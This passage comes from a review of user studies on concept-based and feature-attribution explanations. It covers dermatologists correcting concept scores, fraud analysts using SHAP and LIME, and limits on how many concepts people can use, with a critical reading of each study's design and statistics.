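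The doctors also weren't always trying to make corrections. Furby and colleagues classed 45 of the 93 changes as adjustments, where someone moved a slider part of the way or changed the same concept more than once, often to see how the model would respond. Bogani and colleagues criticise the sliders because a concept that is either present or absent has no obvious meaning at 0.4.

Furby and colleagues conclude that doctors trusted the model too much when they made no corrections. The doctors' diagnoses matched the model's first answer 81.8% of the time without corrections and 65.6% with them, while the model was right 70% of the time. But these percentages correspond to 72 of 88 and 21 of 32 diagnoses, so the study seems to compare cases with and without corrections rather than two groups of doctors. Doctors probably made corrections where they already doubted the model, which would produce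 the same pattern even if they didn't trust it too much.

The researchers also ran a larger study in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model's advice. This study did include groups that saw only the advice, but each person played just one game without help, at the start. With an accurate model, players chose the right move 91.0% of the time when they could see its concepts and 84.6% when they saw only its advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The benefit of seeing concepts was statistically significant across both models, but being able to correct the concepts brought no significant further gain. Each group had only 13 players.

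### Fraud analysts and feature attributions

The most realistic studies of fraud analysts tested feature attributions instead of concepts, but they still show how an explanation can affect professionals who already have a model's score.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional analysts at an online retailer review payments that the retailer's model was unsure about. The analysts first saw only the payment details, then also the model's fraud score, and finally the score with an explanation from SHAP or one of two similar methods. They were right 62.0% of the time with the details alone, 51.0% with the score and 59.7% with SHAP. The score made them faster but less accurate. SHAP seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but its improvement over the score alone was not significant.

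The researchers had selected the payments so that half were fraudulent, far more than analysts normally see. They had also counted every error equally, whatever the value of the order. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai therefore repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*). The team used the actual fraud rate of 15% and let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. They also added two sets of fake explanations, one listing random data fields and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp.

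Their main measure was the share of possible revenue the retailer lost through wrong decisions. On a $100 order, for example, they counted a missed fraud as a loss of $300, to include penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. They counted refusing an honest customer as a loss of $80, because the customer might pay another way but might also never return.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Average time |
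|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 seconds |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 seconds |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 seconds |
| With random fields | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 seconds |
| With irrelevant fields | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 seconds |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more often correct, though it did not significantly reduce lost revenue. None of the real explanations improved decisions further, and overall they slowed the analysts down. They also led to no better decisions than fake explanations did. The column of correct decisions is a poor guide here because an analyst who approved every payment would have been right about 85% of the time.

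The explanations made analysts feel better informed. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. Decisions made with LIME also had the highest revenue loss in the table, although the difference from the score alone could be due to chance.

There were only three analysts, and they saw each kind of support in the same order, so practice may have affected the results. But unlike most tests of concepts, these two studies observed professionals doing their usual job and included comparisons with unaided decisions and with decisions made using only a score. Their disagreement also shows how much a result can depend on the fraud rate and the measure of success.

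In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for explanations they could check against other data and that matched how their team usually made decisions. A concept such as "suspicious delivery" seems closer to what they asked for than a list of data fields. It is unclear whether such concepts would lead to better decisions, because the analysts also said the feature attributions helped them decide where to look.

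An earlier study, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), is also sometimes cited as evidence about fraud experts, but its participants were 102 undergraduates and its alerts concerned people's incomes, not fraud. Participants judged which of a model's alerts were correct. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 59% with the model's confidence score and 61% when SHAP was added. The difference was not significant, and the data ruled out an effect larger than five percentage points in either direction. The study had no group without the model's score.

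The same researchers did consult fraud analysts at a Dutch bank about a different tool, described in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019). The tool shows similar past cases and whether each turned out to be fraud. The analysts found it useful and easy to use, but the evidence that it could improve their decisions came from a simulation, which assumed that users would become more suspicious as more of the similar cases were fraudulent.

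### How many concepts people can use

The sparrow model had six concepts, SkinCon has 48, and Koh and colleagues' bird model used 112. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, tested the effect of longer concept lists. They asked 125 online workers to look at pictures of places, mark which concepts were present, and guess which of four labels a model had chosen. Some participants worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and others saw example pictures for each label instead.

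| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Time per picture | Model's label guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

(For the groups with concepts, the last column shows the label that followed from the concepts they had marked.)

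With 32 concepts, people took more than twice as long as with 8 and missed over 40% of the concepts in the picture. They were hardly better at predicting the model's answer than people who had seen only examples. When asked how many concepts they would prefer, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64.

The researchers recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. That is a reasonable upper limit, but fewer than 32 may still be too many, because recognition had already fallen by about 11 points between 8 and 16. Specialists presumably recognise familiar signs faster than online workers recognise objects in a scene. Success at guessing a model's answer also does not predict success at making good decisions, according to research cited by Amarasinghe and colleagues.

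A model could calculate a diagnosis from 48 concepts but show the doctor only the five that affected it most. This would make the explanation easier to read, but the doctor would be less likely to find a mistake in the other 43. A sign that the detector misses is especially likely to stay hidden, because a concept scored as absent may contribute nothing to the result. Furby and colleagues put their concepts in a scrolling list, which keeps them all available but doesn't ensure that anyone checks them. It may be more useful to display the concepts whose correction would change the diagnosis, including those scored as absent.

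### Whether familiar terms are too persuasive

A doctor may find a model's diagnosis convincing because the explanation, such as "irregular pigment network", sounds like something a colleague would say. If the diagnosis is wrong, the explanation could do harm by making the doctor less likely to question it.

The first study of dermatologists offers some support for this worry. Clinicians accepted 63.0% of the model's wrong diagnoses without explanations and 67.9% with them. The difference was not significant, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of about 11, so explanations may have had no effect or a serious one. Clinicians given explanations also rated their trust about the same when the model's reported certainty was high (6.95 out of 10) as when it was low (6.96).

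Agreeing with a model more often can be an improvement. The model in that study had a balanced accuracy of 81% on its test images, while clinicians using its help reached 73.2%, so the average clinician would probably have done better by following it every time. Clinicians rejected too much of its good advice and accepted most of its bad advice, so trusting it more or less overall would have reduced only one of these errors.

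Other evidence suggests that people do examine explanations. In the email study, visible concepts helped people resist the model's errors. In the eye-tracking study, dermatologists fixed their gaze on different points in an image an average of 22.7 times when they disagreed with the model, compared with 16.7 when they agreed. With the diagnosis alone, the figures were 19.6 and 14.2. The dermatologists evidently weren't accepting every explanation at a glance, though this doesn't prove that they were checking the concepts.

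Specialists can also reject a term that is on an approved list. For harmless moles, the model in the first dermatology study most often gave the explanation "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. It had learned this from one of the dermatologists labelling the training images, who had used the term for most of the moles. Many of the clinicians in the study disagreed with this explanation. When both the clinician and the model diagnosed melanoma, clinicians trusted the model somewhat more if it named the same features they had chosen. This was not true for moles, possibly because of the odd explanation.

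Fraud analysts also noticed bad explanations. They were less confident when shown random and irrelevant fields than when shown real explanations, but their decisions were about as good with either. One analyst said that they ignored explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result.

A plausible explanation is most dangerous when the model and the doctor are likely to make the same mistake. A doctor who half expects to see streaks may become more confident that they are there when the model reports them, even if the detector's output was based only on other signs of melanoma. Looking at the lesion again might not correct this if the streaks are ambiguous.

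None of these experiments isolates the effect of familiar terms. The dermatology explanations combined named features with outlines on the image and, in the first study, a certainty rating, so any of these could have affected trust. A direct test would show specialists the same wrong diagnosis with familiar concepts, with a heat map, or with no explanation. It should also separate wrong diagnoses that come with a visibly wrong concept from those where every concept is right. A careful doctor can find the first kind of mistake by looking at the patient, but in the second kind, everything the doctor checks will seem to confirm the model's diagnosis.
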